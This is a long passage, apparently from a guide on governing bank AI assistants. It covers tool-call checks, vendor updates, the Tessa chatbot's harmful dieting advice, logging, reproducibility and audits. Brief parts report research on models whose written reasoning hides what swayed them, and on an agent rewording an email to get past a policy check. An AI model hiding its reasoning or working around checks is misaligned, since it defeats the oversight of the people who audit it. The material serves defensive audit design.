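GPT-4o was the least cautious of the four models on the credit agent's rules. It wrongly classed 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable by code, compared with 1% on regulatory text, where it looked like the cautious choice. The 71% rests on only 24 conditions, though all four models shifted in the same direction. Classing a judgement condition as checkable is the more dangerous error, because code then approves something that nobody has judged.

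COVER, the remedy Rhodes proposes, collects candidate conditions from all four models and tests the code written for each one. The code must read data that the agent cannot write, respond when that data changes, and give the same result when the record is reworded. The first requirement matters for a rule that forbids the credit agent to mark consent as logged without explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a simple lookup would only show what the agent recorded.

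COVER's tests accepted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, but 3 of those 20 were errors because they still needed judgement. Agreement among the four models alone accepted 41, with 7 errors. COVER therefore makes fewer dangerous mistakes but leaves far more conditions for a judge, and its 15% error rate is too high to support a guarantee.

Rhodes mainly addresses agents that face thousands of outside rules, too many for people to sort. But if a bank assistant has only a handful of tools, the bank's staff can sort the conditions for opening a dispute in an afternoon, before launch, and record who decided each one.

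### Guarantees on actions, lower rates on the rest

Checks restore a guarantee for actions whose preconditions can be stated exactly. If code requires a button press before every call to `open_dispute`, no dispute opens without one, whatever the model does. This guarantee holds only as long as the assumptions behind the check are true, and an auditor can examine each of them.

Checking an assistant's text reduces errors but does not rule them out. *Position* (2026), a paper on certifying the output of neural networks, argues that soundness becomes probabilistic once the verifier is itself a learned model. Using a solver moves the uncertainty to the translation step, because the proof covers only the formulas and a model still has to translate the sentence into them. A bank can guarantee a few statements, such as "Your dispute is open", by having code write them. For those statements, a text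 checker then only has to look for the model making the same claim in its own words.

A check on tool calls runs only when the model requests a call, so it also cannot correct a failure to request one. If the assistant answers the customer with the $480 payment by offering sympathy and a page about fraud, no check on `open_dispute` runs. The bank can add a classifier that looks for unrecognised payments in customers' messages and offers the dispute form whenever the assistant has not. Some customers will still describe the payment in a way that both the assistant and the classifier miss.

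## Approving updates from vendors and model providers

Test results apply to the version of the assistant that the bank tested, and someone will eventually change it. Suppose an editor changes one line in the scripted dispute procedure from "We'll write to you with our decision" to "We'll message you in the app". Comparing the old and new files shows which customers the edit affects, so a ten-minute review is probably enough.

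When the supplier of the bank's language model releases a new version, the bank usually can't compare the numbers inside the two versions, and doing so would show as little as it does for a retrained classifier. The new version may be better at recognising "there's a $480 payment on my card I never made" as a dispute, but also more likely to promise a refund. The bank's staff found by trial and error which instructions kept the old model from making that promise, and those instructions may not work as well on the new one.

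### Seven parts that can change

The model is only one of the parts that affect what a customer reads.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the $480 customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Any reply or tool call may differ |
| Instructions | Staff add "keep answers short" | The reply leaves out the need for written confirmation |
| Documents | An editor updates the page on debit cards | Replies repeat the new deadline, or an error in it |
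| Retrieval | A new component ranks the passages | The model receives the credit card page instead |
| Tools | The dispute system renames a field | The request fails, or the dispute opens with the wrong reason |
| Guardrails | A vendor retrains its classifier | The software stops genuine reports of fraud |
| Serving software | The provider moves the model to different hardware | The same model produces different words |

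The bank's own staff control the instructions and documents, and may edit them every day without thinking of the edits as software releases. An approver can give each combination of the seven parts a release number, so that any edit creates a new release. Changing one part at a time also helps. A new model may take "keep answers short" more literally than the old one did, and a bank that changes the model and the instructions together will have to test them separately to find out which caused a problem.

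### Tessa's "systems upgrade"

A vendor can also make a change without its customer noticing. This seems to have happened to Tessa, the eating disorder prevention bot whose early transcripts showed scripted praise going badly wrong. Its designers had funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and gave the bot only prewritten replies. According to Futurism, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, they tested this version in a six-month trial before NEDA put it on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass (formerly X2AI), the company that ran the bot, added generative AI to all its products.

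Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both sides' accounts of the change to Tessa. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the "systems upgrade", which included an "enhanced question and answer feature". NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both could be right, because a contract can allow upgrades without requiring the vendor to announce them. Cass provided Tessa free of charge, so NEDA may have had little power to negotiate better terms.

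In March 2023 Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline and begin to "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. The helpline had handled contacts from nearly 70,000 people in the previous year, as Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. (Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and the bot were separate.)

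In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The bot's suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that most people would find this advice harmless, but that a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder.

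According to Morris, NEDA first called Maxwell's account a lie on social media. Maxwell said NEDA deleted the post after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, reproduced the problem in her own chat with the bot. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots. Rauws told the Wall Street Journal that Tessa had performed really well "in most cases" and had encouraged users to consult their healthcare provider. That may be true, but it is a poor defence for a prevention bot that tells people at risk of an eating disorder to count calories.

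An earlier complaint came in October 2022, when NEDA forwarded screenshots in which Tessa told the head of another eating disorders charity to choose healthy snacks over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The wording was quickly removed, but the parties never agreed on where it had come from. Rauws said it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design team, said her team had not written it and that it was not part of their rule-based program.

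These statements are compatible too. Tessa ran on a platform with its own scripted material, such as the crisis module, so somebody at Cass may have written the line. Or Rauws may have been mistaken, and a model may have produced it. A dated list of every approved reply, with each writer's name, would have made the line's origin easy to check. Without one, the people who built and ran the bot could not agree on whether the line was part of the script.

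Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported a reply from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson said she didn't know which reply he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA saw generated text months before the shutdown, perhaps without realising a model had written it.

A comparison of Tessa's scripts before and after the upgrade might have shown no difference, because the new feature could add replies without changing the old ones. But a simple program could have checked each reply against the approved list, allowing for blanks such as a name. The first generated sentence would have failed the check, whether or not Cass had told anyone about the upgrade. The line about snacks would also have failed, unless NEDA had approved it.

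A bank with a generative assistant can't use that check, because its generated replies aren't on a list. It has to rerun test conversations instead. Any reasonable test set for Tessa would have included a user asking about food or weight. Conason reproduced the failure within days, which suggests that a tester would have found it, but somebody has to know when to run the tests.

### Getting suppliers to give notice

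The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) summarises a year of discussions with security specialists from financial firms, in a programme with 140 member firms. Members said they still found it hard to understand how suppliers deploy AI, because firms have limited visibility and vendors engage inconsistently. Unless contracts provide for clearer oversight, firms risk "inheriting unknown vulnerabilities".

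These are the firms' own reports, and the FCA states that the summary adds no regulatory expectations. Still, firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance to their regulator. They also found it hard to negotiate a supplier's duties during an incident when the contract said little about them. Firms are therefore better off asking for notice of changes before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

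The contract has to define what counts as a change, or the vendor will decide. For the card dispute assistant, the definition could cover all seven parts in the table. The vendor would give perhaps 30 days' notice of a planned change, tell the bank within a day about an emergency fix, and get the bank's written consent before adding generated text to a product that had none. Cass could hardly have argued that such a contract allowed its upgrade. A large provider with many thousands of customers will probably refuse to negotiate, in which case the bank has to read the standard terms and plan around them.

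The FCA's October 2026 examples of good and poor practice include the warning about "overreliance" on AI providers that O'Hanlon reported. If many banks use one provider, a single bad update can reach all their customers on the same day. Supervisors are likely to ask more about this. According to LawFuel, a speech accompanying the examples confirmed that the FCA is building the Mills Review's recommendations into its current work, and according to that review, validating a general-purpose model once is not enough.

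### Testing and releasing a new version

The first step is to pin the version, which means specifying exactly which version of the model to run. Providers often offer a dated name for a fixed version and a general name that points to the newest version. A bank that uses the general name may get a new model overnight. The bank should use the dated name instead, log the version returned with each reply, and raise an alarm if that version changes. The same applies to the models that classify messages, choose passages or act as guardrails.

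When a new version arrives, the bank runs a fixed set of test conversations through both the old and new versions. The wording will differ almost everywhere, so the bank has to compare the versions on failures it defined before launch, such as a missed dispute or a wrong deadline. The simulated customer and the model grader must also stay the same, because otherwise a better score may only mean that the grader has become more lenient.

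Suppose the old version fails 30 of 2,000 test conversations and the new one fails 24, because 18 of the old failures now pass and 12 conversations that used to pass now fail. If the versions were equally good, each of these 30 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The bank therefore has very little evidence that the new version is better.

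Somebody should read all 12 new failures. If nine of them involve customers whose relatives used the card, the new version probably has a specific fault that can't be seen in the total. Some verdicts will also change by chance because the model samples its words, and running the old version twice shows how many. If 25 verdicts change between those two runs, most of the 30 changes between the old and new versions are probably due to chance.

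Next, the bank releases the new version to a small share of customers. It should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a version so that no conversation switches models halfway through. The bank has about 13,700 conversations a day. If 2% concern an unrecognised payment, that is about 274 a day, and a 1% release would send fewer than three of them to the new version. The bank could find out within days if the new version missed every dispute, but collecting 300 such conversations would take nearly four months. A 10% release would take 11 days but expose ten times as many customers to any fault. A sensible compromise is to start at 1% for a few days to catch gross failures, then move to 10% until the bank has collected the 300 conversations.

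The bank also has to keep the whole previous release ready to run, including the instructions and guardrails that worked with the old model, so that it can switch back if the update fails. The old release may no longer work if the dispute system's fields have changed in the meantime, so the bank should test the switch before it needs it. Switching back stops further errors but doesn't fix earlier ones. If the new version told 40 customers that they didn't need to report a payment, the bank has to identify and contact them.

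### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Pinning a model version does not guarantee that it will keep working the same way. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that this at first looked like normal variation. The cause was three separate faults in the systems that run the models, so a customer who had pinned an affected model would still have received worse answers.

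The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the three faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems.

*Anthropic status* (2025), a blog post by the software developer Willison, quotes a status notice in which Anthropic said that one fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with its impact increasing from 29 August. Another fault affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the older Opus 3 as also affected by the second fault and the incident as resolved on 17 September.

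If a fault like the first one had affected 1% of the bank's replies for those 30 days, about 30,000 replies would have been worse than the ones the bank tested. (The 1% is an assumption, not Anthropic's figure.) Comparing releases would not show this, because nothing the bank controlled had changed.

The practical defence is to run part of the test set every day. With 200 easy test messages that the assistant normally handles correctly, a fault that ruins 1% of replies would cause at least one failure on about 87% of days. One failure could be chance, but failures on four days out of five would justify a call to the provider. The messages should go out at different times and by the same route as customers' messages. If the provider sends all the bank's tests to one group of servers, the tests will miss a fault in another group. Daily tests would still be poor at detecting a fault that makes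 replies only slightly vaguer.

A bank also has to take some of the provider's explanation on trust. In the postmortem that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company states that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that infrastructure faults alone caused the reported problems. A customer could not have told from the replies whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate cut in quality. There is no particular reason to doubt Anthropic's account, and the company published more detail than it usually does.

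### When a provider retires a model

Pinning also stops working when a provider withdraws the old version. Suppose the bank gets 60 days' notice. It might need two weeks to run the test set and read the new failures, two more to adjust the instructions and test again with fresh cases, and another two for the limited release. That leaves about 18 days for anything that goes wrong. Once the notice period ends, the bank can't return to the old model, even if the new one performs worse.

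Once the provider retires the old version, the approver must choose between the new version and no model at all. People may well then find reasons to accept a result they would have rejected a month earlier. The bank can reduce this pressure by testing a successor as soon as one exists and by keeping a second provider's model tested and ready. A hybrid assistant has a cheaper fallback. If the dispute procedure is ordinary code, customers can still reach it through a button while the bank finds a model it can approve.

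The bank could instead download a model and run it itself, so that nobody else could retire it. The bank would then be responsible for the serving software and any faults in it, and the model would gradually fall behind newer ones. Keeping an old version for years is also risky, because fraudsters have longer to learn its weaknesses.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Strict control of updates delays good ones too. US medical device makers can reduce the delay with a predetermined change control plan, under which they ask the FDA to review future changes along with the device itself. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's guide to the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance, explains that the maker can then make the agreed modifications without a separate authorisation for each significant one.

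The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA also explains when a modification still requires a new submission and provides a decision flowchart and example scenarios. UpDoc, the insulin app, has such a plan.

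Such a plan suits changes the maker controls. A maker can promise to retrain its speech recogniser on more accents and describe how it will check the result, but it can't describe what another company's next language model will do. At most, it can commit to conditions such as keeping the same tasks, tests and pass marks, so the plan protects patients only as well as those tests do.

A bank can write a similar plan when it first approves the assistant, although no banking regulator asks for one in this form. The owner of the dispute page could approve a corrected sentence after rerunning the test cases that use it. A new model version with the same tools and permissions would need a run of the full test set, a limited release and the approver's signature. Giving the assistant a new tool, or letting a model write replies that used to be fixed, would require repeating the whole approval process,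 as Tessa's upgrade should have.

Urgent fixes need their own rule, because a bank that discovers people can open disputes on other people's accounts can't wait 11 days for a trial. Staff could be allowed to switch off a tool or send a topic to human agents immediately, but not to add anything without the usual tests. Switching off a tool can also hurt customers. If the bank disables `open_dispute` on a Friday evening, the $480 customer still has to be able to report the payment that night, so the plan should name the phone line or form that takes over.

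## Reproducing and explaining a past answer

By the time a customer complains about a reply, the bank may have changed the assistant several times. Suppose that on 7 April 2026 the assistant opened a dispute for the $480 debit card payment and told the customer, "We'll finish our investigation within ten business days." The bank credited the account while it investigated, which legally gave it more time, and it finished after seven weeks. In December the customer complains that the assistant misled them.

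An auditor now needs to know what the assistant said, whether it would say the same thing again, and why it said it. Stored records show what it said. The auditor has to rerun the conversation to find out whether the assistant would repeat its answer, and change something the model read to see whether that affects the reply and so explains it. Both experiments depend on records saved in April, because those records can't be created in December.

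### What the log has to contain

A transcript would contain the sentence about ten days but not the page the model had just read. A fuller log entry for the same reply might look like this:

```
entry:            conversation 118204, reply 6
time:             2026-04-07 09:14:33 UTC
release:          r-212
model:            dated version name, as requested and as returned
settings sent:    reasoning effort low; no temperature
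instructions:     v41
message:          "yes that one. how long will it take"
passages:         debit disputes page v17, paragraph 3
confirmation:     button pressed 09:14:20 for payment 7731, $480.00
tool call:        open_dispute(7731, 480.00, not_recognised)
code checks:      4 of 4 conditions met
tool result:      case D-55902 opened 09:14:32
text checks:      source support 0.93, passed
reply sent:       "Your dispute is open. We'll finish our
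                  investigation within ten business days."
retry of:         none
previous entry:   hash 8c1f...
```

This entry suggests an explanation. The model received only paragraph 3 of the page, and the exception for credited accounts may be in paragraph 4. The auditor can check that only if the bank kept version 17 of the page, so the bank has to store old documents and instructions as well as their version numbers.

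Logs can also contain false entries. Khatchadourian found that the logs from the experiments for *Replayable Financial Agents* recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software never sent that setting. When the software could not find a decision in a model's output, it filled in a default, and the logs did not distinguish defaults from real decisions. For cases where the decision changed between runs, the software also rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty. A bank can avoid all three faults by logging the request it actually sent, storing the model's raw output beside the software's reading of it, and never rewriting an entry.

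Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and argue that a sound audit needs all five. The sample entry covers most of what they ask for.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | Where the $480 entry covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the assistant did | Tool call, tool result and reply |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals | Checks, confirmation and the retry field |
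| Policy checkability | Whether it followed the rules | Confirmation time, payment number and conditions |
| Responsibility attribution | Which person or component caused it | Release, instructions and page version, if each has a named owner |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Hash of the previous entry |

Nian and colleagues say that existing systems neglect lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity the most. They illustrate lifecycle coverage with an agent that tries to send an email, gets blocked by a policy check, rewords the email and then receives a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked around the check. In the $480 case, a text checker might have stopped a first draft with the correct deadline and let through a second with the wrong one. The log would need to include both drafts to show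 that.

Nian and colleagues rank evidence integrity in four levels. At the first, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents deletion and reordering. The third adds hashes, which are short codes computed from an entry's content. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so changing the April reply would break the link to the next entry. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the bank's system. The bank may still hold the signing key, so a suspicious auditor would want an outside party to keep a copy of each day's last hash. These protections add little delay. One tool that checks tool calls and writes signed, linked records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

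An unaltered log can still be incomplete. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, recorded 48 runs of a simple reconciliation task and then deleted either the first tool call or all the calls from copies of the records. The damaged records still matched one another perfectly because they all lacked the same calls. Checking for the names of required tools caught the deletions in 24 of the 48 runs. Comparing the records with a separate list, made as each tool finished, caught all of them. At a bank, the dispute system's records can serve as that list.

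### How long to keep it

For US debit card disputes, Regulation E requires a bank to keep evidence of compliance for at least two years. A bank that learns of a lawsuit or an official investigation has to keep the evidence until the matter ends. Regulation Z, which covers credit card disputes, also sets two years. Neither rule specifies which fields a chat log must contain, so the bank has to decide which ones it would need to prove what the customer reported and when.

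The retention period shouldn't depend on how the assistant classified a conversation. If the bank kept conversations about disputes for two years and deleted the rest after 90 days, a misclassification could destroy evidence. Had the assistant mistaken the $480 message for a question about statements, the bank would delete the only evidence that the customer reported the payment. Keeping every conversation with a logged-in customer for the full two years is safer.

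However, under the General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, a bank may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and customers can ask it to erase them. The law makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. These should cover the dispute entry, but it is less clear that they cover a message in which the customer explains that they missed the payment because they were in hospital.

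Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a bank may collect, keep and redact evidence, separate from the five dimensions. That seems reasonable, but redaction can remove evidence an auditor needs. If the bank removes the customer's words, nobody can check whether the customer reported an unrecognised payment. A partial solution is to encrypt the free text of each conversation under its own key, restrict who can read it, and delete the key when the retention period ends. The hash chain can still be verified afterwards because the hashes were computed from the encrypted text.

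Suppliers keep copies too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. A bank using that model could not promise that every copy of a chat is deleted when the session ends. It also should not rely on the supplier's copy to investigate a complaint that arrives eight months later.

### Why the same message can get a different answer

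Before rerunning the April conversation, the auditor has to choose what to hold fixed. In a live rerun, the assistant calls the bank's tools again, and they now show that the dispute closed months ago. In a controlled replay, the auditor supplies the stored tool results. But the model may make a tool call it did not make in April, which would have no stored result, so Khatchadourian recommends a rule for handling such calls.

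The model may also be gone. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns. On 22 April 2026, it announced that it would shut down o4-mini on 23 October. A bank whose assistant ran on o4-mini in early April could not rerun the model in December unless OpenAI had sold the bank dedicated capacity for continued access. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models, and its *Model deprecations* page states that requests to a retired model fail.

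Even if the model is still available, its replies vary. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely words, but replies vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely word.

One reason a model may not reproduce a past answer is that computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds a great many numbers to produce each word, so the order of addition slightly changes the result. Usually this doesn't affect which word comes next. But if "ten" and "up" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse which one ranks first, and everything after that word may differ.

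The order changes because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up the sums. Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even when a given batch always produces the same results, the result for one request can depend on which batch it is in. The $480 customer's reply may therefore have depended on how many other people were using the server at 9:14 that morning, which the bank's log does not record.

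*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produced 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The final answer can also change. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%.

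The known fix is to divide the sums the same way for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical outputs from a small model this way, with a 61.5% throughput penalty. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for the serving software SGLang with an average slowdown of 34%. In its tests, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode gave one. Even so, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when normal traffic included a single request requiring determinism, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56%.

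The slowdown was greater for larger models. On models spread over four chips, Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per word fragment. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time, because it keeps more of the fast calculations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. With a slowdown that small, a bank that runs its own model could reasonably leave deterministic mode on for every customer.

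The guarantee holds only for one version of the serving software, one type and arrangement of chips, and one set of fixed choices, so replaying an April answer in December requires the same setup. It also applies only to identical input, so a customer who writes "I didn't make it" instead of "I never made it" may still get a different deadline.

Banks that rent a model from a provider have less control. OpenAI has offered a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but described the resulting outputs as only "mostly" identical. Some newer models do not accept a temperature of zero. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports no custom temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a customer changes the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. An approval file may therefore list "temperature set to zero" as a control when the bank can no longer set it.

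### How often financial agents repeat themselves

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured how much five models' outputs vary when they repeat the same financial task. The three tasks were answering questions from banks' annual filings, writing a client summary in a fixed format, and turning a question into a database query. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched.

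At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs in 100% of runs on all three tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion parameters, did so in 12.5% of runs. On the questions about filings, the rates for the two models of intermediate size were 75% and 56%.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the individual figures are imprecise. With 16 runs per condition, the 95% interval for 12.5% is 3.5% to 36%. The interval for a perfect score extends down to 81%, so 16 identical outputs do not show that a seventeenth would match.

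The study's conclusion about size is weaker. Khatchadourian and Franco argue that variation is a property of very large models, which makes models of 7 or 8 billion parameters uniquely suitable for regulated work. But they tested only one model of the largest size, and the models differed in design as well as size. Xin and colleagues have since obtained identical outputs from a model with 70 billion parameters by changing how the server runs it. The serving software is therefore at least part of the cause, and a bank that chose a weaker model for its repeatability alone might give up accuracy unnecessarily.

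Identical text is also the wrong measure for an assistant that uses tools. *Replayable Financial Agents* covers 2,957 runs on invented cases, in which seven models triaged compliance alerts or handled errors in financial data. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled data errors, all three runs reached the same decision on 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. At a bank, three customers could read the same reassuring reply while a member of staff looks at only one of their cases.

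The reverse happened too. GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order on three compliance cases but reached different decisions.

Some of the scores are easy to misread. One model repeated its sequence of tools on 100% of cases because it never called a tool. Scores also depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so their scores are not directly comparable.

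The models in both studies are now old, but *DFAH-Bench* includes newer ones. On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 compliance and data cases. The measure here is the share of runs that match the most common result for each case.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
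| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These figures are higher than the 84% for Sonnet 4, but they come from a more lenient measure. A case where one run out of three differs still scores 67% here, whereas it counted as a complete failure under the earlier measure. Sonnet 5's 94.2% means that all three decisions matched on between 83% and 91% of cases. Sonnet 4 averaged 83% on the two tasks, so about a year of progress may have made decisions only slightly more repeatable. Both companies have since released successors, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may behave differently.

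The last row of the table shows why the log needs to include each tool's inputs. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs, but its wording of a search of past cases varied. One wording returned no results, while the other returned a record of 50 earlier cases. The three runs would have looked identical in a log that contained only the tools' names.

Two small models in the same study repeated themselves exactly across eight runs of each of the 99 usable cases. Their task required the same four tools every time, much like a bank's coded dispute procedure. This suggests that a fixed workflow can make actions repeatable without changing the serving software, though the task was also simpler.

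### Why the assistant said it

An auditor who wants to know why the assistant promised ten days can look at the sources it cited, the reasoning it wrote, or how its answer changes when the input is changed.

Citations are the easiest kind of explanation to check. The log shows that the model received paragraph 3 of the disputes page, and an auditor can check in a minute whether that paragraph supports the reply. But the model might have produced the ten-day figure without the page, because the figure is common in its training text. In that case, correcting the page would not fix the reply.

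Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but that text may not be a complete record of the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, and planted hints are not much like bank documents, so the exact rates may not carry over.

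More recent evidence is less direct. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded with pretend money for about 30 days under written rules. The models had to state which rules they had checked, and a program tested whether their trades complied. GPT-5.4 passed only 68% of the program's tests of mandatory rules. *LIVEMACE* rightly scores the quality of the stated checks separately from compliance, but neither score shows whether the stated checks determined the trade.

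Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews it. In *DFAH-Bench*, two models judged whether a banking assistant could give a customer access to an expired referral offer. One approved the action in 18 of 20 requests when it could see the assistant's reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it could not. The other blocked the action every time. This result comes from a single task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. Still, the result is a good reason for reviewers to check the facts of a case before reading the assistant's justification.

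A bank may not get the full reasoning anyway. According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Haiku 5.5, responses omit the reasoning text unless the developer requests a summary. Even then, the auditor would be reading only a summary of reasoning that may itself be incomplete.

Tests that change an input are more reliable because they do not depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior. The referral experiment also included requests with no current date, so neither judge could tell whether the offer was still open. The judge that had been swayed by the reasoning approved all 40, so the expiry rule was clearly not controlling its verdict, whatever explanation it might have given.

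For the $480 reply, the auditor could rerun the April conversation 100 times with the passage the model originally received and 100 times with paragraph 4 added. If the wrong deadline appears in 38 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second, the missing paragraph explains most of the errors, and the bank should fix the component that picks passages. If it appears about 38 times in both sets, the auditor should look at the instructions next.

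These tests show what makes an error more likely, but they cannot prove what produced one particular reply. They can also miss a cause when two have the same effect. If the instructions and the page both push the model towards ten days, removing only one of them may change nothing. The tests also need the April model. If the provider has retired it, the auditor can test only its successor, which may have different weaknesses. A bank that expects complaints could run such tests on its most important replies while the model is still available.

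### Whether identical wording is the right demand

None of the guidance on customer assistants from the banking, insurance and health regulators requires proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs, although Khatchadourian and Franco start from the claim that regulators demand it. Banks don't hold human staff to that standard either. A phone agent will word dispute deadlines differently from call to call, and a manager listening to the recordings checks that each customer heard the right deadline.

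Mandl and colleagues' test of equivalence also makes sense for an assistant. Two conversations would need to match only on the payment, the reason, the deadline and what the customer still has to do. Suppose the bank reruns the $480 conversation 100 times and gets 100 different wordings, 97 with the right deadline. A test for identical wording would give the worst possible score, just as it would if all 100 deadlines were right, so it would not reveal the three wrong deadlines, which the approver needs to know about.

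The more repeatable system can be the worse one. In another *DFAH-Bench* test, the two judges each ruled on 108 constructed situations three times. One was 98.7% consistent across repeats but matched the written rules in only 54.5% of its verdicts. The other was 93.1% consistent and matched the rules in 82.6%.

Exact repetition is still valuable because it helps investigators find errors quickly. Speed matters because an assistant that gives a wrong deadline may repeat it to thousands of customers before anyone notices, whereas a bank can retrain a single phone agent who makes the same mistake. If the April reply comes back word for word, the auditor can change one paragraph, rerun the conversation and attribute any difference to that paragraph. Without exact repetition, a rare error may not reappear. If the assistant gives the wrong deadline once in 200 runs, 20 reruns have less than a 10%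 chance of showing it, and the auditor would need about 600 for a 95% chance. A failed attempt to reproduce a complaint is therefore very weak evidence that the customer is mistaken.

Exact repetition also lets an outsider prove that a stored reply came from the stated model by running the model and comparing the replies. But a signed log gives most of that assurance, and it still works after the provider retires the model.

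A sensible policy would require reruns to produce identical actions, identical code-inserted sentences, and equivalent content in everything the model writes. A bank that runs its own model should also be able to repeat answers exactly for investigations, since this now adds little overhead. The difficult part is deciding in advance which content has to match. If the bank's list includes the deadline but omits the need for written confirmation, 100 reruns could all pass while every customer misses that step.

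## Investigating a failure and deciding who answers for it

Once an auditor has found out why the assistant promised a decision within ten business days, the bank still has to determine how many other customers read the same promise and what it owes them. The customer with the $480 payment complained in December about a reply from April, so the assistant may have been repeating the promise for eight months.

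### From one complaint to everyone affected

The bank should start by preserving the evidence. Before staff correct the page behind a wrong reply, somebody has to save the old page, the instructions and the rest of the release, and stop the scheduled deletion of any conversations that might matter. The bank should ask the customer for screenshots, and ask its model supplier to keep whatever copies it still has. If the assistant is still giving the wrong deadline, the bank can use code to answer questions about deadlines with an approved text in the meantime.

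Next, the investigator finds which release produced the reply and when the bank introduced and withdrew it. Those dates narrow the search, but if the fault is in the component that picks passages, several releases may share it, and the search may need to extend beyond those dates.

Then the investigator looks for the source of the statement, because each possible source needs a different fix. The ten days could have come from an error on the page, an incomplete passage, the model itself, or a member of staff who took over the chat.

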